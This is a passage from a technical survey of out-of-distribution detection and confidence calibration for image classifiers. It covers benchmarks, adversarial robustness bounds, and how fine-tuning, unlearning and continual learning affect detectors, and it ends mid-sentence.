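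Failure detection is designed around the user's need for a warning when the classifier's answer is wrong. On this view, the detector should flag the candlelit pizza if the classifier calls it stew and accept it if the classifier calls it pizza. Averly and Chao generalize this in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) with a definition that depends on the deployed model. An input $x$ with correct label $y$ belongs to the "accept" group if the classifier's answer $f(x)$ equals $y$, and to the "reject" group otherwise. A selfie always belongs to the "reject" group, because no dish is the right answer.

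They present the older definitions as special cases. Accepting every familiar object is right if the classifier labels all of them correctly. Rejecting everything that looks different, as some researchers propose, is right if the classifier is perfect on ordinary images and always wrong on altered ones. An alarm can therefore be correct under one definition and an error under another:

| Upload that raises an alarm | Classifier's answer | Full-spectrum detection | Rejecting any visible shift | Failure detection |
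|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candlelit pizza | Pizza | False alarm | Correct | False alarm |
| Candlelit pizza | Stew | False alarm | Correct | Correct |
| Daylight pizza | Stew | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
| Selfie | Any dish | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Suppose users upload 1,000 candlelit food photographs. The classifier labels 600 of them correctly, and the detector flags 300, including 250 of the 400 errors. For full-spectrum detection, all 300 flags are false alarms, a rate of 30%. For failure detection, the detector catches 62.5% of the errors and wrongly flags 50 of the 600 correctly labeled photographs, or 8.3%.

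Averly and Chao tested both extremes on four sets of images whose classes all appear in ImageNet. They used a standard ResNet-50 network and CLIP's version of it, which learned from images paired with text. The softmax threshold accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images.

| Test images | ResNet-50: labelled correctly | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: labelled correctly | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
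| ImageNet-V2, a later collection made in a similar way | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| ImageNet-R, with objects in other styles | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because networks mislabel them | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

Accepting all the sketches would mean accepting ResNet-50's wrong answers on three quarters of them, and rejecting them all would discard the quarter it got right. The detector performed unsatisfactorily under either definition. It flagged 34% of the sketches, about seven times the intended false-alarm rate. It also accepted 65.7% of them, although ResNet-50 classified only 24.1% correctly, so it must have accepted wrong answers on at least 41.6% of the sketches.

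The model-dependent definition requires the detector to accept inputs that the classifier gets right by luck, which would be a tenth of them if it guessed blindly among ten dishes. The definition also doesn't suit every purpose. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) point out that systems that keep learning need to find new classes. A mislabelled candlelit pizza doesn't help a developer looking for dishes to add to the classifier, because pizza is already one of its classes.

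The line between a new class (semantic shift) and a new look (covariate shift) can be unclear. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is just an unusual animal. The labels don't determine which kind of shift the cat is.

### Full-spectrum benchmarks

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three benchmarks to test detectors when the ID test set includes familiar objects with a changed appearance. For one, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The ID test set contained 10,000 more MNIST digits, 26,032 house numbers and 9,298 digits from another collection, USPS. The outliers included letters and pictures of clothing with a similar background to MNIST.

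Without the added digits, the softmax score separated MNIST from the letters and the clothing with AUROCs of 88.8% and 99.4%, respectively. Adding the digits lowered these figures to 32.5% and 39.7%. Most of the legitimate digits were now house numbers, and the detector usually scored a letter as less likely to be out-of-distribution than a legitimate digit.

They also tried a score that uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. These statistics mostly reflect style, such as contrast and texture, rather than what the image shows. On the original test, without the added digits, this score had an AUROC above 99.7% for every set of outliers, so a detector could do almost perfectly on that benchmark without recognising any digits.

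Their proposed repair subtracts the style. Let $p(x)$ be the estimated density of the features from the network's last layers, and $p(x_n)$ the density of the first-layer statistics. With higher scores meaning more OOD, the score is

$$s_{\text{SEM}}(x) = \log p(x_n) - \log p(x).$$

If content and style are independent, $p(x)$ is the density of the content times the density of the style, so the subtraction leaves only the content. The AUROC rose to 96.7% for letters and 80.2% for clothing. But the new score was worse at detection where style is a good clue. Without the added digits, it separated MNIST from photographs of textures with an AUROC of only 77%, compared with 99% for softmax.

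The repair helped less with natural photographs. On a benchmark built around CIFAR-10, the new score had an average AUROC of 75.7% on the outliers most like the ID data, compared with 71.6% for softmax and 72.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Results on the third benchmark, of chest X-rays, were erratic. When the ID set included X-rays from other hospitals, softmax had an AUROC of 11% on CT scans and the new score had 99.5%. But the new score reached only 52.5% on CIFAR-10 pictures, which look nothing like chest X-rays.

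Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to ImageNet. Their ID test set combined 45,000 ordinary test images with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and 10,000 images altered by blur, noise and similar corruptions. On outliers that resemble ImageNet, most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC, with softmax falling from 76.0% to 60.8%.

Softmax did much worse than that average on the added images. An AUROC over a mixed ID set is the average of its parts' AUROCs, weighted by size. The added images make up 50,000 of the 95,000, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. For the average to be 60.8%, the AUROC on the added images must have been about 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

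MOS, a method that arranges the classes in groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result, 69.7%, came from a network trained on randomly altered pictures and paired with a suitable score. Such training also tended to improve ordinary detection, so a network can become more robust to changes in appearance without getting worse at detecting new classes.

The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on the ordinary images to 54% on the combined set. Many of the images counted as false alarms in this benchmark may therefore be images the classifier got wrong.

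### New classes without a new look

The opposite test changes the classes and keeps the appearance as constant as possible. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky made a set of outliers called ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes come from. They removed any class that contained, or belonged to, one of the 1,000, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also removed pairs that people can't reliably tell apart in a picture, such as violas and violins. After 26 hours of checking by hand, 31,807 images from 637 classes remained.

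The ImageNet-OOD paper compared nine scores, averaging each one's results over 13 networks. On an earlier set of outliers drawn from a different source, the better recent methods beat softmax by 3 to 5.5 points of AUROC. On ImageNet-OOD, none beat it by as much as one point. Much of the apparent progress therefore seems to have come from detecting that the outliers were a different kind of picture.

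They also replaced the ordinary ImageNet pictures with altered ones and scored the results under both definitions. The last column counts mislabelled ID images as inputs to detect, along with the new classes:

| ID images | Score | AUROC for new classes | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | Softmax | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Ordinary ImageNet | Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ImageNet-R | Softmax | 48.0% | 76.1% |
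| ImageNet-R | Energy | 38.9% | 66.4% |
| Sketches | Softmax | 46.4% | 76.8% |
| Sketches | Energy | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The energy score on sketches looks worse than guessing in one column and fairly useful in the other, even though the images and scores are the same. In every comparison, softmax was the best of the nine methods at detecting failures. Averly and Chao likewise found that softmax did best on misclassified images, but that no method was consistently best for new classes.

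Replacing the softmax probability with the largest logit shows how a method can gain under one definition and lose under the other. The change raised the AUROC for new classes by 0.7 points and lowered the AUROC for failures by 2.8. The largest logit ranked the images from new classes almost exactly as softmax did, but it made ImageNet pictures that the classifier had mislabelled look more normal. This helps if the detector should accept every ImageNet picture, but hurts if it should catch the classifier's mistakes.

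To check whether the altered pictures were flagged simply because they were further from the training data than the new classes, the researchers used a separate network, not trained on ImageNet, to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet picture. When they compared groups of images at similar distances, the energy score and two other recent scores still flagged ImageNet-R pictures more readily than new classes. In one case, they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, which the network still recognised with 98% confidence. Before the zoom, each score had ranked the picture as more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Afterwards, the figure was 95% for softmax, 84% for energy and about 61% for the other two.

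The researchers also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no ID data, so no group of images should look more OOD than another. The result for ImageNet-OOD was about 50%, as expected. But the detectors flagged blurred images as OOD and rated noisy ones as especially normal, which suggests that some of their sensitivity to appearance comes from the network's structure rather than from training. Structure can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors rated ImageNet-R as more normal than ImageNet on untrained networks but less normal on trained ones.

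### Data that change over time

Most of these tests compare two fixed collections, whereas deployed systems usually see gradual change. Among the image sets, ImageNet-V2 comes closest to this because researchers built it about a decade after ImageNet using a similar procedure. In Averly and Chao's test, a threshold meant to flag 5% of images flagged 6.1% of ImageNet-V2 with ResNet-50 and 4.6% with CLIP. The later date made little difference compared with the switch to sketches, where 34% were flagged.

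Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Temp-SCONE*, study a classifier and detector on a sequence of changing data. They build on SCONE, which trains on a mixture of labelled ID images and unlabelled images from deployment. SCONE pushes the energy of ID images well below the level that marks an outlier, so that familiar objects are less likely to be flagged when they look different. They report that SCONE performs considerably worse when the data move to a new domain.

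Their addition watches the share of images whose confidence $c(x)$ is below some level $\delta$, and tries to keep that share steady from one period to the next:

$$\bigl|\,P_t(c(X) < \delta) - P_{t-1}(c(X) < \delta)\,\bigr| \le \epsilon.$$

For example, if the model's confidence was below 70% for 10% of food photographs in May and 14% in June, the drift is 4 percentage points. Training penalises the drift if it is larger than the tolerance $\epsilon$. On two image collections that evolve over time, this training gave better accuracy on corrupted images and more reliable OOD detection than SCONE. On a sequence of unrelated datasets, the two methods performed about equally well.

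Steady confidence isn't always desirable, though. If the June photographs are harder to label, a well-calibrated classifier should be less confident about them, and penalizing a drop in confidence could hide that difficulty.

### Confidence calibration under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of how reliable confidence remains when inputs change. They tested image, text and advertising data. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the distortions grew stronger.

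Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated confidence on ordinary and mildly distorted test images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortions increased. When categories in the advertising data were replaced with random ones to simulate change, temperature scaling made the probabilities worse. The most reliable method was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

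A temperature chosen for one set of inputs stays fixed when the inputs change, so the model's confidence can become miscalibrated. Suppose the food classifier is 85% accurate in daylight, and its developer chooses a temperature that brings its average confidence down to 85%. In candlelight, accuracy falls to 65%, but average confidence falls only to 78%. The expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so it is at least 13 percentage points, even if it was close to zero in daylight.

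Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes a system encounters in deployment. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore used natural changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain and wildlife photographs from other places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks.

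For single models, the most effective step was to add unrelated pictures to the calibration examples. The researchers used photographs of textures, about one for every ten ID examples. With these pictures, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data. Adding them helped even with medical images, which look nothing like the textures. This is probably because low confidence fits the unrelated pictures best, so including them raises the temperature and lowers the classifier's confidence on every input.

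This would also explain why, on several of the tasks, the methods that improved calibration on shifted images made it worse on ordinary ones. A developer who expects little change may be better off without the textures. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. However, adding textures often harmed ensembles, and the best approach for them was to calibrate each member in the ordinary way before averaging.

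Good calibration under shift can conflict with a stable false-alarm rate. Suppose the food classifier is right on 95% of daylight photographs and 70% of candlelit ones, and reports those same percentages as its confidence. A softmax detector that flags everything below 80% confidence would accept the daylight photographs and flag all the candlelit ones. In full-spectrum detection, all of those flags are false alarms, and an overconfident classifier that reported 95% for both would avoid them. For failure detection, the calibrated classifier is better, because its alarms fall on the photographs it is more likely to get wrong.

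### Inputs chosen by an adversary

An attacker can search for inputs that defeat a detector, so the harm doesn't depend on how often such inputs turn up by chance. In the running example, if someone can alter selfies slightly so that their scores fall by 1.5, the detection rate for those selfies drops from 91% to 44%. If the scores fall by 3, it drops to 5%, the same rate at which ordinary food is flagged. The false-alarm rate and the AUROC on the developer's test set don't change, so neither would reveal the attack. An attacker could also raise the scores of legitimate uploads to overwhelm the reviewers.

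Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can easily compromise existing detectors, and that adding a detector gives attackers another target. Lee and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on adversarial images, but this was a weaker test because the images were designed to fool the classifier, not the detector.

Passing a test against known attacks doesn't rule out a better attack, so some researchers look for bounds they can prove. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein compute a limit on how confident a network can become when every pixel of an outlier may change by a small amount. The calculation follows a range of possible values through the network. If the inputs to a layer lie within $r$ of the values $c$, then its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc + b$, where $W$ contains the layer's weights, $|W|$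 their absolute values and $b$ its constants. At the end, this gives an upper limit $\bar g_{kj}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $j$. For every permitted alteration $x'$,

$$\max_k p_k(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\bar g_{kj}}}.$$

If an outlier has logits 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and no permitted alteration can change the gap between two logits by more than 1, then the top logit can lead the other two by at most 1.2 and 1.3. The probability of the top class therefore can't exceed 64%, and the maximum for each of the other classes is lower. A detector that flags everything below 90% confidence will catch this outlier whatever permitted alteration an attacker makes.

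The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation ignores how values in a network vary together. For an ordinary network, the final bound is often uselessly close to 100%, so the researchers train the network to keep it low. The guarantee covers only small alterations of the particular outliers for which it was computed.

Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) deals with inputs far from the training data, where ordinary ReLU networks can become extremely confident. Their method combines the classifier with density models of ID and OOD inputs. If those models give an input a probability $w$ of being ID, then its confidence with $K$ classes is at most

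$$w + \frac{1-w}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $w$ at 10%, the bound on confidence is 19%. The design of the density models ensures that $w$ approaches zero far from the training data, so confidence there approaches its minimum of $1/K$. The bound helps little when the density models wrongly score a selfie as food, because $w$ is then close to 1.

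## What happens when the model changes

Softmax, energy and distance scores come from a trained network, so almost any update to its parameters changes the scores. This change may not show up in the classifier's accuracy. Suppose an update to the food classifier adds 3 to every logit of every upload. The predictions and the softmax score stay the same, but every energy falls by 3. If the energies were spread like the scores in the running example, a threshold that used to catch 91% of selfies would now catch 5%.

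Distance scores can go wrong even when every logit stays the same. A network's last layer multiplies the feature vector $h(x)$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If an update applies a rotation $R$ to every feature vector and rotates the weights to match, the two changes cancel:

$$(W R^\top)(R\,h(x)) = W h(x).$$

Suppose a typical pizza photograph has features (3, 0), and the detector's stored mean for pizza is also (3, 0). After a quarter turn of the feature space, the same photograph has features (0, 3), but the stored mean is still (3, 0). With the identity matrix as the covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the photograph's features and the stored mean rises from 0 to 18.

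A developer can repair the first detector by scoring the calibration set again, and the second by recomputing the stored statistics. But an update can also make the network give ID and OOD inputs the same scores or features, and then no new threshold or mean will separate them. Which kind of damage dominates depends on whether the developer is adapting the model to new data, deleting something it learned or teaching it new classes.

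### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested its effect on detectors built on CLIP. CLIP turns images and text into vectors. It classifies a photograph by finding the label whose phrase, such as "a photo of a pizza", has the vector closest in angle to the photograph's.

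They concentrated on prompt learning, which leaves CLIP's image and text encoders frozen and changes only the phrase. A method called CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from 16 labelled images per class. CoCoOp also adjusts those vectors to suit each image. If $c_k(x)$ is the cosine similarity between an image and the $k$-th label, their preferred score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is

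$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = -\max_k \frac{e^{c_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j(x)/T}},$$

where the developer chooses the temperature $T$ for the dataset. The outliers came from four collections of scenes, textures and nature photographs.

| ID data | Tuning | Accuracy | Outliers missed (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, varied objects | none | 92.9% | 15.3% |
| | CoOp | 95.3% | 6.4% |
| | CoCoOp | 95.0% | 5.0% |
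| Food-101, dishes | none | 86.1% | 3.0% |
| | CoOp | 85.5% | 2.7% |
| | CoCoOp | 87.3% | 1.9% |
| Oxford-Pets, breeds of cat and dog | none | 89.1% | 3.0% |
| | CoOp | 93.4% | 0.8% |
| | CoCoOp | 93.3% | 0.5% |

Detection improved in every case, including the one where accuracy fell slightly. But the improvement depended on the score. With another version of CLIP, tuned with CoOp on Caltech-101, the detector missed 6.2% of outliers using MCM and 26.4% using the same formula at CLIP's default temperature.

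Prompt learning changed the angles by only a few degrees. On Caltech-101 it happened to bring ID images closer to their labels and move outliers further away, so an angle threshold set before tuning would probably have given fewer false alarms and detected more outliers. The published results don't test this, because FPR95 uses a new threshold for each tuned model.

The benefit may not extend beyond the classes used for tuning. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that prompt learning separates ID from OOD images better in general, but that detection drops significantly when the ID images come from classes or styles absent from the tuning data. The paper links the drop to CLIP losing some of what it learned before tuning, since the tuned models relied less on the foreground object.

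Prompt learning can improve detection on one test while making confidence less accurate on another. In *M-PFT* (2026), CLIP's calibration error on classes missing from the tuning data rose from 4.43% to 12.63% after tuning with CoOp. The user supplies the names of these classes and expects the model to recognise them, so they are not OOD. According to *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), tuned models are underconfident about the classes they trained on and overconfident about the rest.

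Some methods tune the prompt while the model is in use. *D-TPT* (2025) found that the basic version, test-time prompt tuning, made CLIP more accurate but less well calibrated on average across eleven datasets. If the tuning starts over for each image, the whole procedure is still one fixed function of the image, so a calibration set that goes through the same procedure gives a valid fixed threshold.

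Detection also depends on how the model is tuned. *EulerLoRA* (2026) compares ways of training adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and images of house numbers as outliers, standard tuning with one adapter missed 49.3% of outliers. The best version, which used two adapters and averaged several randomised predictions, missed 37.4%. A developer who measured detection with one tuning method and deployed another could badly misjudge how many outliers the deployed model would miss.

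Leaving the encoder unchanged may avoid the problem. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a large frozen encoder and unlabelled ID images to separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The two datasets look much alike, yet the AUROC was 94.3%, close to that of fine-tuned models. A developer could keep such an encoder fixed for detection and update a separate classifier as often as necessary.

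### Removing something the model has learned

A developer may have to delete part of what a model knows, for example to comply with a privacy law. Machine unlearning methods try to do this without retraining from scratch. In *Don't Break the Boundary*, Peng, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual methods aim to lower accuracy on the deleted data without accounting for the boundary that a detector relies on. They also argue that a deleted class should become OOD, so if the food classifier has to forget curry, the detector should start flagging curries.

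Researchers removed 10 of the 100 classes from a network trained on CIFAR-100. One common removal method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the removed classes. Another fine-tunes the network on those classes with random labels.

| Method | Accuracy on kept classes | Outliers from other datasets missed | Deleted-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 74.5% | 41.0% | 83.5% |
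| Gradient ascent | 73.7% | 54.3% | 81.8% |
| Random labels | 75.4% | 44.8% | 49.2% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 74.2% | 40.3% | 41.2% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the kept classes by less than a point, which a developer might easily accept, but it raised the share of outliers missed by 13 points. For the scenes in LSUN, that share rose from 21.9% to 53.7%. The damage also depended on how long the unlearning ran. With 50 passes through the data instead of 25, the share of outliers missed was 44.8%, but accuracy fell to 71.5%.

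Peng and colleagues train a small set of extra weights with two opposing terms. For an image $x$ from a deleted class, the first term is

$$\log \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{kept}} e^{L_j(x)},$$

where $L_j(x)$ measures how closely the image's features match class $j$. Minimising it makes the image a poor match for all the kept classes at once. The second term holds images from the kept classes close to the centres of their own classes. The method preserved detection of other outliers, but the detector still accepted about two in five images from the deleted classes.

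A model retrained from scratch without the deleted classes would be the natural standard of comparison. But the retrained model in this experiment made no more passes through the data than the unlearning methods did and reached only 40.1% accuracy, so it is weak evidence of what full retraining would achieve.

Later updates can undo earlier deletions. When the researchers deleted a second group of ten classes by training the same extra weights again, the detector again accepted 84.0% of images from the first group, almost as many as before any deletion. When they used separate weights for the second deletion and penalized interference with the first, the detector accepted 42.1% of those images.

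### When new classes keep arriving

Continual learning changes both the model and which inputs count as OOD. Once the food classifier has learned ramen, its detector has to stop flagging it. Gupta and colleagues count classes from later tasks as OOD until the model learns them. This suits a system that has to notice new dishes, but the set of outliers shrinks with every task, so a change in AUROC could come from the outliers or the model. ElAraby and colleagues use outliers that belong to none of the tasks. For the food classifier, selfies would stay OOD throughout, so any decline in detecting them would come from the model.

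They define OOD forgetting on that basis. Let $\text{AUROC}(T_i \mid \theta_t)$ measure how well the model separates images of task $i$ from the outliers after it has learned task $t$. If $N$ is the last task, the OOD forgetting for task $i$ is

$$D_i = \text{AUROC}(T_i \mid \theta_i) - \text{AUROC}(T_i \mid \theta_N).$$

If the classifier separates pizza and curry from selfies with an AUROC of 95% just after learning those dishes, and 70% after learning eight more, the OOD forgetting for the first task is 25 points. Forgetting is ordinarily measured as the loss of accuracy on the same task, which can differ from the loss of AUROC.

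ElAraby and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each. One of the training methods they tested, iCaRL, stores a few examples from each old class and trains on them again alongside the new ones. Its accuracy on the first two classes stayed high through all five tasks, but the AUROC of the energy score for those classes fell by 35 points.

To look for a common cause, they measured how much each training method changed the network's features. Across methods, this drift had a correlation of 0.88 with lost accuracy but only 0.37 with lost detection. The second correlation was not significant ($p = 0.27$). If drift and lost detection were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would still appear 27% of the time. They conclude that different mechanisms cause the two losses. But the reported correlations and $p$-values imply that they compared only about eleven methods.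 With so few, a measured correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so feature drift may well contribute to OOD forgetting.

### Falling scores and crowded features

ElAraby and colleagues drop the minus sign from the energy, so a *high* energy means an input looks ID. With iCaRL, the mean energy of images from the first task fell from about 18 when the model had just learned them to about 6 after the fifth task. Outliers averaged between about 6 and 8 throughout. A threshold of 12 would have separated the two averages at the start, but by the end it would have flagged the average first-task image as well as the average outlier. No other threshold would have done much better by then, because the two groups overlapped.

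Accuracy can survive this because it depends only on which logit is largest. Suppose a pizza photograph first gets logits of 18 for pizza and 8 for curry. After several updates it gets 6 for pizza, −4 for curry, and 1 and 0 for two newer dishes. The answer is still pizza, and pizza still leads curry by 10, but the energy has fallen from 18 to 6. Training on stored examples keeps the old classes in the right order without controlling the size of their logits, while training on new classes pushes the newer logits up. ElAraby and colleagues call the resulting difference between old and new tasks the confidence gap. It makes energies hard to compare across tasks, since the same value has a different meaning for pizza than for ramen.

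Distance-based detectors face a second problem, called manifold crowding. As the model learns new classes, their features occupy space that used to be empty. With iCaRL, the median distance from an outlier to its nearest in-distribution neighbour fell by about 28%, from 2.20 to 1.59, although the features of the old classes had moved little.

Some of that fall is unavoidable. If a selfie is 2.2 away from the nearest pizza and a newly added bowl of ramen is 1.6 away from the selfie, the selfie's nearest distance drops to 1.6 even though the pizza hasn't moved. A network trained on all the classes together would also have less empty space than one trained on only two. The fall alone doesn't prove that detection got worse, because detection also depends on how far new ID images are from their own neighbours. The Mahalanobis score did badly in these experiments, with an average AUROC of 58.4%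 for iCaRL on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.9% for energy. But ViM, which combines features with logits, reached 77.9% with another training method, WA, almost level with energy.

### Recentring the scores of each task

The repair that ElAraby and colleagues propose, TOOD, leaves the network as it is. It computes a separate energy for each task $t$ from the logits of the classes introduced in that task, $C_t$:

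$$E_t(x) = \log \sum_{c \,\in\, C_t} e^{f_c(x)}.$$

It then takes stored examples from each task and finds their mean energy $\mu_t$ for their own task. In the simpler of two versions, it shifts every task's energies so that their means match that of the most recent task, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and keeps the largest result:

$$S(x) = \max_t \bigl( E_t(x) + \mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu_t \bigr).$$

Suppose the old task covers pizza and curry, and the new one covers ramen and sushi. Stored examples of the old dishes have a mean energy of 6 for the old task, and stored examples of the new dishes have a mean energy of 16 for the new task. The repair therefore adds 10 to every old-task energy.

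| Upload | Old-task energy | New-task energy | Ordinary energy | Old-task energy plus 10 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 7 | 2 | 7.0 | 17 | 17 |
| Ramen | −3 | 16 | 16.0 | 7 | 16 |
| Selfie | 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 11 | 11 |

The selfie scores as more food-like than the pizza under ordinary energy. After recentring, the selfie has the lowest score, and a threshold of 13 separates it from both dishes.

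A single rescaling of the ordinary energy could not do this, because any increasing function keeps 7 and 8 in the same order. Recentring uses two numbers for each upload and changes one of them. The pizza gains 10 points because its energy came from the old task, while the selfie gains only 3 because most of its energy came from the new one.

The method doesn't require the task an upload belongs to, only a record of when each class arrived, which the developer already has. But it relies on outliers getting little energy from the old classes. If the selfie's energies were swapped, to 8 for the old task and 1 for the new one, recentring would raise its score to 18, and it would still rank above the pizza.

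The second version uses the median instead of the mean and also matches the spread of the energies, which makes it less sensitive to unusual stored examples. Both versions can add a bonus of half the gap between an input's two highest task scores. The reasoning is that an ID input usually belongs clearly to one task. In the example, the bonus raises the pizza to 24.5, the ramen to 20.5 and the selfie to only 12.5. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the bonus raised AUROC by 2.4 points for a training method called DER and lowered it by 1.1 points for another, BiC.

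The improvement requires recentring each task's energies, not just treating tasks separately. When the researchers divided each task's energies by their own spread without recentring them, the AUROC fell by an average of 3.6 points. With recentring, it rose by 3.1. The method needs few stored examples. On CIFAR-10, the results levelled off between 50 and 100 examples in total across all five tasks.

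### Uneven gains

The next table gives results for the simpler version on CIFAR-10. Each AUROC is an average over the tasks learned so far and then over all stages of training.

| Training method | Accuracy | Softmax AUROC | Energy AUROC | Recentred energy AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 72.7% | 69.0% | 61.2% | 69.3% |
| BiC | 77.5% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 71.6% |
| LwF | 67.9% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
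| iCaRL | 80.9% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| WA | 80.2% | 74.2% | 78.1% | 78.3% |

The largest gain from recentring was 8.1 points for DER, which brought the energy score level with uncorrected softmax. A developer using DER could have got almost the same result by choosing softmax at the start. For BiC, recentred energy was better than both uncorrected scores. WA already adjusts the weights of old and new classes to keep their logits on a similar scale, so recentring had little left to correct.

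The small average gain for iCaRL is surprising because recentring recovered most of the 35 points lost on its first task. That recovery alone should have raised the average by more than 0.6 points, so the gains on other tasks and at other stages were presumably small or negative.

Longer task sequences gave mixed results. With CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, recentring raised BiC from 65.6% to 68.4%, but iCaRL scored 58.4% with recentring, below the 61.5% of plain softmax. With ImageNet in 100 tasks, recentring raised BiC from 59.2% to 65.2% and lowered WA from 70.1% to 65.7%. The 4.4-point loss for WA is larger than most of the gains on CIFAR-10, though ElAraby and colleagues describe it as marginal. The ImageNet figures come from a single run.

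The paper also compares recentring with a method that fine-tunes the model for ten passes through the data to widen the gap in energy between ID inputs and outliers. For iCaRL on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 73.5%, compared with 66.5% for recentring. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning made iCaRL slightly worse. Recentring takes less compute and is less drastic.

Even the best combination in the table, WA with recentred energy, missed an average of 59.3% of outliers when its threshold accepted 95% of ID images.

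### Why recentring cannot restore lost separation

A real network's logits and features change together, so ElAraby and colleagues built an artificial problem that let them change each separately. It had 16 classes, each a cluster of points on the surface of a sphere in 16 dimensions, with the outliers at the centre. They trained a small network on two classes at a time.

When the clusters stayed well apart and only the number of outputs grew, a gap of about 18 units of energy opened between the newest task and the oldest. Recentring raised the AUROC by up to 5.1 points. With the outputs fixed and the clusters forced to overlap, the AUROC fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and recentring recovered essentially none of the loss.

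Recentring can only use differences that remain in the logits. If a selfie and a pizza photograph get the same logits, every calculation based on the logits gives them the same score. Applying the same correction to distances didn't help on real images either, and lowered the average AUROC by 0.76 points. ElAraby and colleagues suggest training the network to keep its classes apart from the surrounding space, but leave that for later work.

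### Which detectors hold up best

Gupta and colleagues tested more than 450 combinations of training method and detector on CIFAR-100, which they split into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. One of their baselines retrains on all the data seen so far whenever a new task arrives. Its parameters change at every step, so it shows whether updating a model is enough to damage detection. These are AUROCs for the softmax score:

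| Training | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data seen so far | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| New data plus a store of 2,000 old examples | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| DynamicER, which adds new parts to the network | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |

Detection with the baseline was no worse after 20 tasks than after 5, so the decline in the other rows comes from learning new classes with little or no access to the old data. A changing model can keep its ranking of ID and OOD inputs, though its threshold may still need to change after each update.

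Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better detection. With ten tasks, DynamicER averaged 59.6% accuracy and LwF 45.6%, but LwF had the higher AUROC, at 61.3%.

Simple scores that use only the network's outputs, such as softmax, the largest logit and energy, gave the most consistent results. The Mahalanobis score was among the worst, perhaps partly because of how the benchmark applied it. After each task, the researchers added statistics for the new classes but did not recompute those of the old ones, so the detector compared features from the updated network with means for the old classes from an earlier version. This is the mismatch in the rotation example. A developer who kept some old examples could recompute the means, which might improve the results. The Mahalanobis score did much better with iCaRL, which classifies images by their distance to stored class averages, than with other methods,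 and even beat its result on the baseline that retrains on everything.

Training with outliers, or outlier exposure, helped some methods and harmed others. With ten tasks, it raised the softmax AUROC of the method with 2,000 stored examples from 64.8% to 71.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy. With iCaRL, it reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 24.9% and also lowered the AUROC.

Privacy rules or limited memory may prevent a developer from storing any old examples. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) address that case in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, and count the classes of the next task as OOD. They freeze a large pretrained encoder and train only prompts and a classifier on top. Detection was still much worse for old tasks than for recent ones, so freezing the encoder doesn't prevent the problem if the other parts keep changing.

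Their classifier passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped functions with different centres. Narrow bells respond only to values close to their centres, which makes it easier to tell an ID input from a slightly different outlier. Udayangani and colleagues use narrower bells for older tasks. The width for task $t$ out of $N$, as a fraction of the normal width, is

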